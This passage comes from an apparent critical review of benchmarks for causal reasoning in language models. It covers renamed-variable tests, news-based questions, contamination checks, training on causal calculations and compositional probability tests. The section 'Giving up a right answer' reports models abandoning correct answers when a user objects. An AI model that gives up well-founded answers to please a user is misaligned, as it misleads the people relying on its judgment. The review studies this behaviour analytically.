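Yu and Zhou asked for an immediate yes or no in all of these comparisons, so the models couldn't write down a graph or do arithmetic first. They also tried CausalCoT, the step-by-step prompt from the CLadder paper, on the small models. Between 15% and 70% of the replies, depending on the model, contained no readable answer. Yu and Zhou conclude that the prompt doesn't suit models of this size, but they cut each reply off after 256 tokens, which may have stopped many calculations before they were finished.

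Some models did better with other help, such as example questions with answers. Without examples, Qwen2.5-14B got 64.0% of the intervention questions right in their original wording. After seeing five examples, all in the original wording, it got 72.2% of the renamed questions right. The examples may have taught it to compare the percentages in the questions, which isn't necessarily causal inference, but it can't have needed the familiar words to do this.

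DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost 3.2 points on CLadder's intervention questions, about half the average drop for the nine larger models. Around a fifth of its replies contained no usable answer, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Clarke and colleagues provide stronger evidence about recent models. GPT-5.5 in reasoning mode scored 94.1% on CLadder's invented-word questions, almost the same as on its ordinary ones. It scored 95.2% on a set in which the causal relationships defy common sense, where a model that answered from its knowledge of the world should have done badly. These results are strong evidence that GPT-5.5 doesn't need familiar words to do well on CLadder. They don't rule out shortcuts based on the numbers, because renaming the variables leaves the numbers in place.

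Training also affects how much a model depends on familiar words. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* trained a 14-billion-parameter model on causal calculations, some with meaningful variable names and some with random four-letter strings. The model scored 93.5% on CaLM, a benchmark of similar calculations, and 86.5% on problems that require adjusting for a confounder. A version trained only on meaningful names scored 89.1% and 76.3%. Training with meaningless names apparently made the model rely more on the structure of the problem.

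### Commonsense questions without their nouns

The largest drops in Yu and Zhou's study were on two tests of everyday causal knowledge. CRASS has 274 four-option questions about what would have happened if something had been different. e-CARE asks which of two options is the more likely cause or effect of an event, and Yu and Zhou used 1,000 of its questions. Neither benchmark lists its variables, so their program replaced every noun.

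| Test and models | Original | Nouns replaced | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS, small models | 74.8% | 47.8% | 25% |
| CRASS, larger models | 91.6% | 62.0% | 25% |
| e-CARE, small models | 68.3% | 57.2% | 50% |
| e-CARE, larger models | 81.1% | 63.0% | 50% |

The averages for the small models leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer to every question.

The argument that a good reasoner should be unaffected by replacing familiar words does not hold for commonsense questions. A CLadder question gives the causal relationships and the probabilities, so the names are only labels. In a commonsense question, readers must supply the causal relationships themselves, and they need the nouns to know which ones are relevant. For example, a question might describe a waiter who dropped a glass on the pavement and ask what would have happened if he had dropped it on a pillow. If the nouns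 are replaced, the question becomes what would have happened if X1 had dropped X2 on X4 instead of X3, and nobody can tell whether X2 would have broken.

Yu and Zhou also found that models were more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the program replaced more nouns. On e-CARE, this happened 21% of the time with up to two nouns replaced and 37% with eight or more. They take this as evidence that models rely on familiar words, though they call the correlation modest. We would also expect this correlation if each replaced noun made the question harder for anyone to answer.

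These drops therefore provide very little evidence about whether the models can reason causally. They confirm that the models use knowledge about glasses and pillows, but the original questions require that knowledge. Giving the altered questions to people would show how much of the drop is unavoidable. If people also fell from above 90% to about 60% on CRASS, no part of the models' drop would need to be explained by a weakness in the models.

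### Questions about later news

Chi and colleagues used the second method. They distinguish between retrieving causal knowledge (level 1) and deriving causal knowledge that is new to the model (level 2), a distinction that borrows from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. They hypothesize that language models can only do level-1 reasoning, so the models should do worse when the events are new.

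To test this, Chi and colleagues collected BBC and Guardian articles published between January 1 and April 29, 2024, and used OpenAI's models to turn them into questions. Each question asks for a cause or an effect and comes with a short background passage. The resulting benchmark, CausalProbe-2024, has three sets.

- **CausalProbe-E**, the easy set, has 3,461 questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote by imitating an example from an older dataset.
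- **CausalProbe-H**, the hard set, has the same number of questions from the same articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised each article, extracted true cause-effect pairs, and then made up false ones to serve as wrong options.
- **CausalProbe-M** has questions with between one and four right answers, written with GPT-4o mini.

The next table compares scores on the first two sets with scores on three earlier benchmarks. COPA and e-CARE consist of short commonsense questions from before 2023, and CausalNet is a newer set that ChatGPT generated. The date under each model's name is when its training data ended. All the scores are from 2024 and are weak evidence of how current models perform.

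| Benchmark | LLaMA 2 7B (Sep 2022) | LLaMA 3 8B (Mar 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Sep 2021) | Claude 3 Opus (Aug 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe-E | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe-H | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Every model did worst on the two sets about later news. On CausalProbe-M, all four did worse still when they had to pick every right answer and no wrong ones. When they could miss some right answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 75% and Claude about 85%, so their usual mistake was overlooking a true cause or effect rather than accepting a false one.

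### Newness or harder questions?

Chi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to how recent the articles are, reasoning that news is close to everyday life and contains few specialist terms. They also say that scores fall steadily as the benchmarks get newer, but three of the four models scored about seven or eight points higher on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE.

The two CausalProbe sets also come from the same articles, so they are equally new, but each model scored five to seven points lower on the hard set. That difference must come from how the questions were written, and it is nearly as large as the six-to-ten-point gap between e-CARE and CausalProbe-E. The number of options may also affect scores. COPA and e-CARE offer two, so guessing gives 50%. CausalProbe-M must offer at least four, and if the other two sets offer four, guessing on them gives only 25%.

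Faulty questions explain a little of the drop. Chi and colleagues gave each of 260 questions from the hard set to three volunteers, and at least two of the three agreed with the official answer on 232 questions. On those 232, Claude's score rose from 69.2% to 73.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 67.1% to 69.8%, while LLaMA 2's fell slightly.

People scored higher than the models on these questions. Before the main check, 17 volunteers each answered the same 20 questions from the hard set and averaged 87%. All had at least a master's degree, and 20 questions is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that most of the questions were answerable and that the models of 2024 had a real weakness.

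That weakness may not be in level-2 reasoning. Each question comes with a passage, and Chi and colleagues define finding a cause in the passage as level 1. If an article says that a strike delayed the trains, a reader can pick "the strike" by understanding the article, without discovering anything about causes. A new event can also involve a familiar causal relationship. A model whose training data includes nothing about a particular strike in 2024 may still have been trained on thousands of reports of earlier strikes delaying trains. Chi and colleagues accept that their models' training data may include similar events.

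Researchers could isolate the effect of the articles' newness by running the same procedure on older articles, such as ones from 2019. If a model whose training data ended in 2022 did much better on the 2019 questions than on the 2024 ones, while a model trained on data from both years did equally well on both sets, familiarity with the articles would be the likely reason.

In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked models whether sentences from medical abstracts stated a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Some sentences came from a collection used to train most of the models, and others from after 2024. For the models trained on that collection, accuracy on the old and new sentences differed by less than 1.5 points. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models' failures come from a lack of structured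 causal representation, not from too little exposure to examples.

The design is good, but the models were too weak to support that conclusion. The models trained on the collection got between 17.5% and 25.1% right, and guessing would get 25%. If a model can't do the task at all, having seen the sentence before won't help it. The same comparison would be much more informative with a model that scored 80%.

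Another option is to remove questions that models can answer from memory. *METER* (2026) builds its questions from four public datasets and drops those that models can solve without the accompanying text. This works with old material, but a different model might still remember a question that passed the filter.

### The Min-K% Prob check

Chi and colleagues also used Min-K% Prob to try to confirm that their articles were new to the models. The method comes from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023). It is based on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a low probability, while a text from its training data contains fewer.

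The method looks up the probability that the model gave each token, keeps the lowest k%, and averages their logarithms. For example, if a text has ten tokens and k is 20, only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, the logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, and the average is about −5.8. If the probabilities in a second text are 0.1 and 0.2, the average is about −2.0. The second text has the higher average, so it is more likely to be in the training data.

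Chi and colleagues report the same quantity with the minus sign removed. With k at 20, LLaMA 3 8B averaged 12.2 on COPA and 13.0 on e-CARE, but only 7.3 on CausalProbe-E and 7.8 on CausalProbe-H. Without the minus sign, a smaller value means that the model found the text *less* surprising, which Shi and colleagues treat as a sign that it was in the training data. *Gap-K%* (2026) gives the same rule, classifying a text as training data when its score, with the minus sign kept, is above a threshold. Chi and colleagues mistakenly say that smaller values mean fresher text. Their results actually suggest that CausalProbe is more familiar to LLaMA 3 than the older benchmarks are.

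LLaMA 3 8B still probably hadn't seen the text, because its training data ended in March 2023, months before the articles appeared. Those dates are much better evidence than the check, which was probably measuring something other than prior exposure. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the CausalProbe questions, and text written by one language model may be easy for another to predict. A long passage also gives the model more context for guessing the next word than COPA's short sentences do. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) reports that the original method depends on text length and gives unstable results on short texts.

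Even in better conditions, Min-K% Prob is far from conclusive. Shi and colleagues tested it on old and new Wikipedia articles about events, where its average AUC was 0.72. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would rank the training text higher about 72% of the time, while random guessing would do so 50% of the time. On 512-word excerpts from books, the AUC was 0.88. The method can help compare similar texts, but it can't show that a benchmark is new.

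### Why a fresh test expires

CausalProbe was new only to models whose training data ended before 2024. A 2026 model's training data probably includes many of the source articles, later reports on the same events, and perhaps the questions themselves, which have been online since Chi and colleagues published them.

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* later tested its model on CausalProbe-E too. Wizwand's *Causal Reasoning on CausalProbe-E*, a web page that collects benchmark scores, lists figures from February 2026 that appear to come from that test: 80.3% before the model was trained in causal calculation and 80.5% after. Both scores are higher than Claude 3 Opus's 75.8%, but the model came out in 2025, so its training data may include the articles.

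The training that raised the model's accuracy on CaLM from 27.2% to 93.5% did not improve its accuracy on CausalProbe-E. Either what the model learned was too narrow to help with news stories, or CausalProbe-E mostly measures reading comprehension. The second explanation fits the way the questions were made.

Researchers can renew a test like this with little work, since a program does most of the writing. But a new edition may be easier or harder than the last, so a change in scores between editions wouldn't show whether models had improved. Including some questions about older articles in every edition would give researchers a fixed point of comparison. Questions with invented words stay useful longer because they don't describe real events that models could have read about, though generated questions can still have shortcuts like those in CLadder.

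### Does next-token prediction rule out causal reasoning?

Chi and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for their hypothesis. Language models predict each token from the ones before it. In statistics, they say, models of this kind assume that past values determine the current one. But the order of words in a text often differs from the order of cause and effect. In "The school closed because it had snowed", the effect comes first. They argue that a model trained this way can reuse causal statements it has often seen but struggles to grasp the causal relationships in unfamiliar text.

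The premise about word order is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Predicting one thing from another doesn't require assuming that the first causes the second. A doctor predicts an infection from a fever, although the infection caused the fever. Any probability distribution over three words can be written as

P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

and this is true whatever caused the words. To predict how the sentence about the school continues, it helps to know that "because" introduces a cause and that snow closes schools. Learning to predict text can therefore reward a model for learning about causes, even when the text mentions them in reverse order. Chi and colleagues partly concede this when they say that models may have seen the same meaning expressed in different ways and can therefore still get complex cases right.

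Their argument also implies that a model will repeat a familiar statement when it conflicts with the text in front of the model. Some models do make this mistake, and *METER* reports that models often fail to stay faithful to the passage on questions about interventions and counterfactuals. But GPT-5.5 scored 95.2% on the CLadder questions that defy common sense, which shows that a model can avoid this mistake even though it produces its answers one token at a time.

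A defender could reply that recent models succeed because of later training that rewards correct answers, and that predicting text would not have been enough. That may be right, since the model that reached 93.5% on CaLM did poorly before this training. But this claim is weaker than the original. It concerns what a model learns from a particular kind of training, whereas Chi and colleagues argued that the mechanism itself is the obstacle, and the rewarded models still use that mechanism.

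## Asking the same causal question in another form

A model may answer one version of a causal question correctly and another incorrectly, even though the causes and effects are the same. Suppose it reads the treatment example and concludes that the treatment does harm. It may have mixed up the recovery rates of the mild and severe patients. It may have read the text correctly but used the wrong method, comparing the raw rates. Or it may have adjusted for severity and answered correctly, then backed down when the user objected that treated patients recovered less often. All three errors lead to the same final answer, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change one thing at a time, such as the wording, the hints about which method to use, or the user's reaction.

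### Stories told backwards

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built short stories from known causal graphs. A language model invented events, and the researchers linked them into a chain, such as art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser. The model then wrote a sentence for each link, making clear that the first event caused the second. In the forward version of a story, causes come before their effects. The reversed version of this example opens with the fundraiser, explains that the wine tasting made it possible, and then says that the exhibition led to the tasting.

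The researchers showed GPT-4o a story and asked whether one event had caused another, directly or indirectly. It did very well on forward stories and much worse on reversed ones. The stories had causal chains of 4 to 20 events, and accuracy on reversed stories tended to fall as the chains got longer. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step or showing it solved examples made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models had the same weakness. We would expect this if the models treated whichever event came first in the story as the cause.

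The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write out the whole causal chain, and a program then read the answers off that chain. On reversed stories, this method was about 50% more accurate than the others, and it worked as well as it did on forward stories. GPT-4o could therefore work out the causal order from the text, but it often didn't use that order when asked about a single pair of events.

The gain disappeared when GPT-4o received both its own chain and the story and had to answer the question itself. Yamin and colleagues suspect that seeing the story again leads the model back to the shortcut. But GPT-4o also replaced the program that read the chain, so either change could explain the result. Giving GPT-4o the chain without the story would show which change matters.

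GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, did about as well on reversed stories as on forward ones. The weakness therefore seems limited to models that answer without much intermediate reasoning.

### Stories that contradict common knowledge

In other stories, the events come in causal order but have surprising effects. In one, a woman's stressful job causes her to lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her happier, and her happiness improves her cognitive function. According to the story, the job led to her happiness, but a model that relies on common knowledge will answer that it didn't.

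The researchers ran a similar test with chains from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web. They asked GPT-4o which direct or indirect links would be atypical, such as one from streambank erosion to higher prices. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for some stories, and the others combined real sentences from the web. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent.

| Source of sentences | Conflict with GPT-4o's prior knowledge? | Plain question | Step by step | Extracted chain |
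|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Web | no | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Web | yes | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

The last column makes the extraction method look better than it is. The prompt required GPT-4o to arrange all the events in a single chain, so it couldn't mark two events as unconnected. Copying the order of the story would have been enough, since these stories all ran forwards. The reversed stories are better evidence for extraction, because copying their order would get every pair backwards. On CauseNet graphs with forks and colliders, where a single chain is the wrong shape, extraction brought no significant improvement. GPT-4o's accuracy on those was only a little lower than on simple chains.

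Denying a link is also sometimes reasonable. One web story is meant to express the chain bankruptcy → bad credit → rejection → anger. But the sentences about bad credit concern rejected loan applications, while the sentence about anger describes a bully who has suffered rejection. A careful reader could well deny that the bankruptcy caused the anger.

Graduate students recovered the intended graph from at least 97% of the stories they checked. But they were given a list of the events and asked to reconstruct a chain, and GPT-4o also did well on that version of the task. Having people answer the yes-or-no questions too would show how much of the 39-point drop on web stories is a failure by the model.

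### Rewording a calculation and removing its label

CauGym, the training and test set from *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, makes similar changes to calculations. Its questions cover seven quantities, including average treatment effects, direct and indirect effects, and bounds on counterfactual probabilities. For most of these quantities, a model must give a yes-or-no answer and a figure to four decimal places.

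The researchers started with a 14-billion-parameter model and briefly trained it on worked solutions. They then compared five ways of training it further, with 3,500 questions for most methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate correct worked solutions.
- **DPO and KTO** use a fixed collection of good and bad solutions. DPO compares them in pairs, while KTO labels each one separately.
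- **PPO and GRPO** have the model attempt the questions itself and reward correct final answers in the right format. PPO uses a second network to estimate how well an attempt should have gone, and GRPO compares it with the model's other attempts at the same question.

They tested the results on the original CaLM questions and on five altered versions.

- **Rephrased:** The whole problem has new wording. One item asks how traffic congestion affects "appearance" among people with low congestion.
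- **Omitted:** The wording is new and the instruction naming the quantity is gone. The same traffic item no longer mentions the "effect of treatment on the treated".
- **Deconfounding:** The model has to adjust for a confounder. One item asks how market demand affects stress when talent influences both.
- **Redundant:** The problem includes two true but useless facts. One item asks about the effect of "axcm" on "gitz" through "chfs", and adds two probabilities about "ddzl".
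- **Insufficient:** Two necessary facts are missing. One item asks for an upper bound on the probability that better attendance would have given a student strong leadership skills, but provides only one of the three figures needed.

The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the two methods in each of the last two columns averaged.

| Version | Before further training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO and KTO | PPO and GRPO |
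|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 70 | 55 | 93 |
| Rephrased | 47 | 62 | 49 | 86 |
| Omitted | 34 | 40 | 31 | 90 |
| Deconfounding | 39 | 54 | 39 | 84 |
| Redundant | 50 | 66 | 50 | 90 |
| Insufficient | 52 | 54 | 56 | 82 |

Only the rephrased version tests wording alone. All the trained models lost some accuracy on it, but far less than the 39 points RoBERTa lost on reworded Corr2Cause claims.

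Comparing the omitted version with the rephrased one is the best test of whether a model can choose a method, because both have new wording but only the rephrased one names the quantity. After supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 62% on the rephrased version to 40% on the omitted one, so the model could often carry out a method that it couldn't choose. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 fell from 65.2% to 37.5%. Models trained with PPO and GRPO did slightly better when the quantity wasn't named.

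Models with similar scores on the original questions can differ greatly in this ability. One GRPO variant, trained without a reward for writing its reasoning in the required format, scored 94.1% on the original questions but only 65.1% on the omitted ones.

The researchers also sorted the errors by type. After supervised fine-tuning, the model chose the wrong variables to adjust for in 73% of the omitted questions about natural direct effects. Before that training, nearly all its errors on the omitted version were "unexpected" behaviour, such as repeating itself. The model therefore learned from PPO and GRPO partly how to finish an answer, which isn't specific to causal reasoning.

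In the deconfounding item about market demand, these are the chances of low stress, with work-life balance and health held fixed:

| Talent | Share of people | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.88% | 76.71% | 87.70% |
| High | 38.12% | 71.14% | 86.10% |

As in the treatment example, the difference has the same sign in both groups, so a model can correctly answer "no" from either group alone. To calculate the overall drop of 12.5 points, it has to weight the differences of 10.99 and 14.96 points by the groups' shares. The deconfounding questions also contain about twice as many probabilities as the rephrased ones, so lower scores on them may partly reflect longer calculations.

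The insufficient version is a weaker test than it seems. The prompt specifies what to write if a question lacks information, and every question in this version does, so a model that always gave this reply would score 100%. Mixing in complete questions under the same prompt would show whether the model can distinguish them from incomplete ones.

### A question with the wrong answer in the key

More seriously, the official answer to the original traffic question is wrong. The question asks whether people with low congestion would have been *more* likely to have high "appearance" if their congestion had been high. The official answer is yes, but high appearance has a probability of 43.58% when congestion is low and 5.11% when it is high, so they would have been less likely to have it. The rephrased and omitted versions ask whether the probability would be lower, which makes the official answer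 correct. The rephrased version also leaves out the statement that congestion affects appearance.

If other questions of this type have the same error, training taught the GRPO model to follow a faulty answer key. This would help explain why OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on average treatment effects but only 30% on the effect of treatment on the treated, where the GRPO model scored 90%. It might also explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored eight points higher on the rephrased questions than on the originals, since the rewriting may have corrected some of the questions. The researchers instead take that result as evidence that DeepSeek-R1 is robust to paraphrasing. Someone should check the key before treating the GRPO model's 38-point lead over o3 on the original questions as a difference in causal ability.

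The training helped much less on other benchmarks than on the original questions, perhaps partly because the training questions were constructed the same way as the original ones. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder and from 43.3% to 47.2% on CLEAR, which tests understanding of causal graphs.

### Training on causal simulators

In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) trained a model on causal systems written as computer programs. GPT-5 wrote each program one variable at a time, using up to ten variables with meaningless four-letter names. Running a program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual, so the supply of training questions is almost unlimited.

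A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters read the programs and predicted the value of every variable after a change. The researchers kept its correct solutions and trained it on them, starting with two-variable programs and moving up to four, six and eight. This gradual increase worked better than using the same number of questions about only the smallest or only the largest programs.

| Model | Programs with meaningless names | Medical programs |
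|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, no such training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The model gained 24 points on programs like those it had trained on and 13 on medical ones, so about half the improvement carried over to new subject matter. It also got better at medical problems written in ordinary language, so it must have learned something that didn't depend on the format of the code. On those problems, training on programs worked better than training on ordinary-language descriptions, and training on both worked best.

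CauSim and CauGym teach different parts of the task. A CauGym model often has to work out which formula applies, and in the omitted version the question doesn't name the quantity. In CauSim the program includes every rule, so the main difficulty is tracing the effects of a change without error. One wrong variable makes the whole answer wrong, which may be why even GPT-5.5 scored below 50% on programs with meaningless names. The trained model scored 31.1% on medical programs, lower than an untrained Qwen model of similar size, so the training did not make up for starting from an older model.

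### Judging an explanation instead of choosing an answer

*CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) turns questions about news articles from CausalProbe's hard set into four tasks each. The model must answer the question, judge whether the text contains enough information to answer it, judge whether a proposed causal chain is correct, or rate a conclusion. The four ratings include "correct but prone to error" and "incorrect but prone to correctness". Each task comes in four wordings: the original, a paraphrase, a version with an irrelevant cause or effect, and a version with an invented word in place of a real name.

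| Model | Answer the question | Enough information? | Is the chain correct? | Rate the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 85.5% | 56.0% | 41.6% |
| Grok 4 | 99.4% | 71.7% | 76.8% | 34.6% |

Changing the task affected scores far more than changing the wording. Averaged over the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for the four wordings ranged from 64.7% to 80.9%. Scores differ between tasks partly because guessing gets about half the answers right on the two middle tasks and a quarter on the ratings. Still, Claude almost always answered the original questions correctly but scored only about ten points above guessing when it judged causal chains. Grok 4 did much better than Claude on chains and worse on the other two new tasks, so the best model depends on the format.

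Li and colleagues think the models scored so well on the original questions because they had trained on the news articles. That may be part of the reason, but the scores in the first column are averages over all four wordings, including the one with invented names, so the models didn't need the exact text. They might still recognise an article with one name changed, though. Finding an answer in the accompanying passage is also easier than checking every step of an explanation.

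### Giving up a right answer

None of these tests involve a user who disagrees. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 cases from ten fields, such as medicine, history and law. Each case describes a situation and makes a causal claim about it. Some claims rest on a sound design, such as a randomised trial, and others on a mistake, such as looking only at survivors. Students wrote the first cases, language models produced more from them, and people reviewed the results. The published error rates come from subsets of 100 to 1,360 cases, so they don't describe the whole benchmark.

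In one test with 304 cases, the researchers challenged the model's first answer and recorded whether it changed.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 87% | 21% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 85% | 13% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 62% | 38% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 27% | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 82% | 21% | 76% | 5% |

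This comparison isolates the effect of pressure, because the case and the claim stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially answered 294 of the 304 cases correctly, but only 83 of its final answers were correct, so misreading or ignorance can't explain the drop.

A challenge can prompt a model to reconsider its answer, so a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model simply gave in. GPT-5.2 corrected most of its wrong answers and kept most of its right ones, which suggests that it reconsidered the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected all of its wrong answers, but there were only ten, and it abandoned three quarters of its right ones. A neutral request to check the answer would show how much of the change comes from being asked again rather than from disagreement.

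*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) argues that many failures come from how models answer under pressure, not from a lack of causal knowledge. Chang, who also worked on CausalT5k, used a judge that checked whether a model's answer followed from its own reasoning. The judge didn't have the answer key and the models weren't retrained, yet they got better at both accepting valid claims and rejecting invalid ones. This supports Chang's view, unless the judge contributed causal knowledge that the models lacked.

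### Too sceptical or too confident

Models also reject valid claims and accept invalid ones without any pressure. On a set of 100 cases, 50 valid and 50 invalid, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 60% of the valid claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 40%, GPT-5.2 rejected 10%, and GPT-4 Turbo rejected none. All four rejected at least 96% of the invalid claims, so a test with only invalid claims would have missed the problem.

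In one case, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat and the match lights. Claude Haiku 3.5 answered that striking the match did not cause it to light, because oxygen and other conditions were also necessary. The model followed the story correctly but applied the wrong standard, checking whether the strike was sufficient on its own instead of whether the match would have lit without it.

The benchmark's standard isn't always clear, though. The claim about the match counts as valid because the mechanism is plausible. In another case, the claim is that Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s happened because the government financed its deficits by creating money. All six models tested judged this claim valid, but the official answer is that it's invalid because the story includes no comparison between this policy and an alternative. The match story has no such comparison either. Of the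 42 cases that at least four of the six models got wrong, 33 were about history, so it would be worth checking whether others have the same problem.

It is even harder to say how often models accept claims that the evidence doesn't support. On 1,000 cases with a known flaw, five models named the flaw 77% to 91% of the time, but in roughly half of all cases they named it and still failed to give an appropriate final answer. For example, GPT-4o acknowledged that national wealth could explain the correlation between chocolate and Nobel laureates, but concluded that the evidence weakly supported a positive relationship. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this kind of error in 55.2% of cases, yet on the separate set of 1,360 cases it accepted only 1.5% of invalid claims. The cases and the scoring differ, and a cautious answer like GPT-4o's could count as an endorsement under one scoring scheme but not another.

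For counterfactuals, models could also answer that the claim was conditional, meaning that the story didn't settle it. Geng and colleagues report "hallucination" rates of 34% for Claude Haiku 3.5, 27.5% for GPT-3.5 and 3.5% to 8% for three newer or larger models. They define hallucination in one place as inventing a causal mechanism and in another as giving a definite answer to an unsettled question, so the rates are only a rough guide to how often models give definite answers when they shouldn't.

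The opposite error is refusing to commit when the answer is clear. In one example, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. GPT-5.2 wouldn't say that the machine would have stayed silent if he hadn't pressed the button, reasoning that a timer might have set it off. Estimates of how often this error occurs vary widely. Geng and colleagues list excessive use of "conditional" in 15% of GPT-5.2's answers, but in discussing Bob's machine they say the model defaults to "conditional" 92% of the time. They also put GPT-5.2 12 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on counterfactuals, while Chang reports a gap of 55 points. Different cases or prompts may explain these discrepancies, but it is still unclear whether GPT-5.2 makes the error occasionally or almost always.

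## Checking linked answers and written derivations

A model can get a single causal question right through recall, a shortcut or luck. Getting several related questions right in these ways is harder, and an examiner can also check whether the answers are consistent with each other. In *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answers about the parts of a causal path combine to give its answer about the whole path.

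### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

They measured effects with the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which Pearl defined in 1999. It is the probability that an outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it:

PNS = P(Y true if X were true, and Y false if X were false)

For the severe patients in the treatment example, the PNS is 10% if the treatment never prevents a recovery, because 50% would recover with it and 40% without it.

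Among cases where the cause and the outcome both occurred, the probability of necessity is the share in which the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. Here it is 20%, the lowest value consistent with the table of patients. Among cases where neither occurred, the probability of sufficiency is the share in which the cause would have produced the outcome. Out of 100 severe patients, 60 would stay ill without the treatment, and the treatment would cure 10 of those 60, or about 17%.

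If the cause never prevents the outcome, an assumption called monotonicity, the PNS equals the average treatment effect, which is 10% for these patients (50% minus 40%). Without this assumption, their PNS could be anything from 10% to 50%.

### Multiplying along a chain

Suppose Ann's mood at a party can affect Ben's, and Ben's can affect Cara's. At 60% of parties Ben is happy if Ann is and unhappy if she isn't, and at 50% of parties Cara's mood depends on Ben's in the same way. Ann's mood determines Cara's only when both links hold, so the PNS for the whole chain is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

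Maasch and colleagues proved that this multiplication is correct under three main conditions:

- **Monotonicity.** Suppose Ann's happiness always made Ben unhappy and Ben's happiness always made Cara unhappy. Both links would have a PNS of 0, but Cara would always be happy exactly when Ann was, so the whole chain would have a PNS of 1.
- **Independent chance elements and no hidden confounders.** Otherwise the parties where Ben depends on Ann might tend to be the ones where Cara doesn't depend on Ben. The two links could then hold together at anywhere from 10% to 50% of parties.
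- **No way around the middle variable.** If Ann could also cheer Cara up directly, the product would leave out that route.

A "link" can contain several variables and branches, as long as every route passes through the variables at its two ends. The probabilities of necessity and of sufficiency don't multiply in this way, even when all three conditions hold.

Suppose a model answers 0.8 and 0.7 for the two links and 0.56 for the whole chain, and all three answers are wrong. They are still consistent, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Maasch and colleagues call answers valid if they are close to the truth and consistent if answers that should be equal are close to each other. Combining these two properties gives four classes.

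| Class | First link | Second link | Product | Direct answer for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and consistent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Valid but inconsistent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Invalid but consistent | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Invalid and inconsistent | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The researchers classified models as "valid" based on the product. They also scored each link separately because errors in the links can cancel out. For example, a model that swapped 0.6 and 0.5 would still get the right product.

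As with the causal sure-thing principle, a model can be consistent without reasoning well. For example, a model that assumed every effect copies its cause would be consistent, because it would answer 1 for each link and 1 for the whole.

### The candy party

The test problem has eight party guests. Each will be happy if they get at least seven candies, and all but the first, Xinyu, will also be happy if certain other guests are. Xinyu's mood can affect Yasmin's by several routes, but all of them pass through Celine and then Daphne, so the effect can be divided into three links: Xinyu to Celine, Celine to Daphne, and Daphne to Yasmin.

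The models read how many candies each guest got and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Yasmin is happy, or whether she would be if Xinyu were unhappy regardless of the candies. For each pair of guests, the researchers asked these questions for 1,000 random distributions of candies and calculated the PNS from the answers, so the models never had to state a probability. The researchers then resampled the answers to get 1,000 estimates, and counted a model as valid on a quantity if at least 90% of its estimates were within a tenth of the true value.

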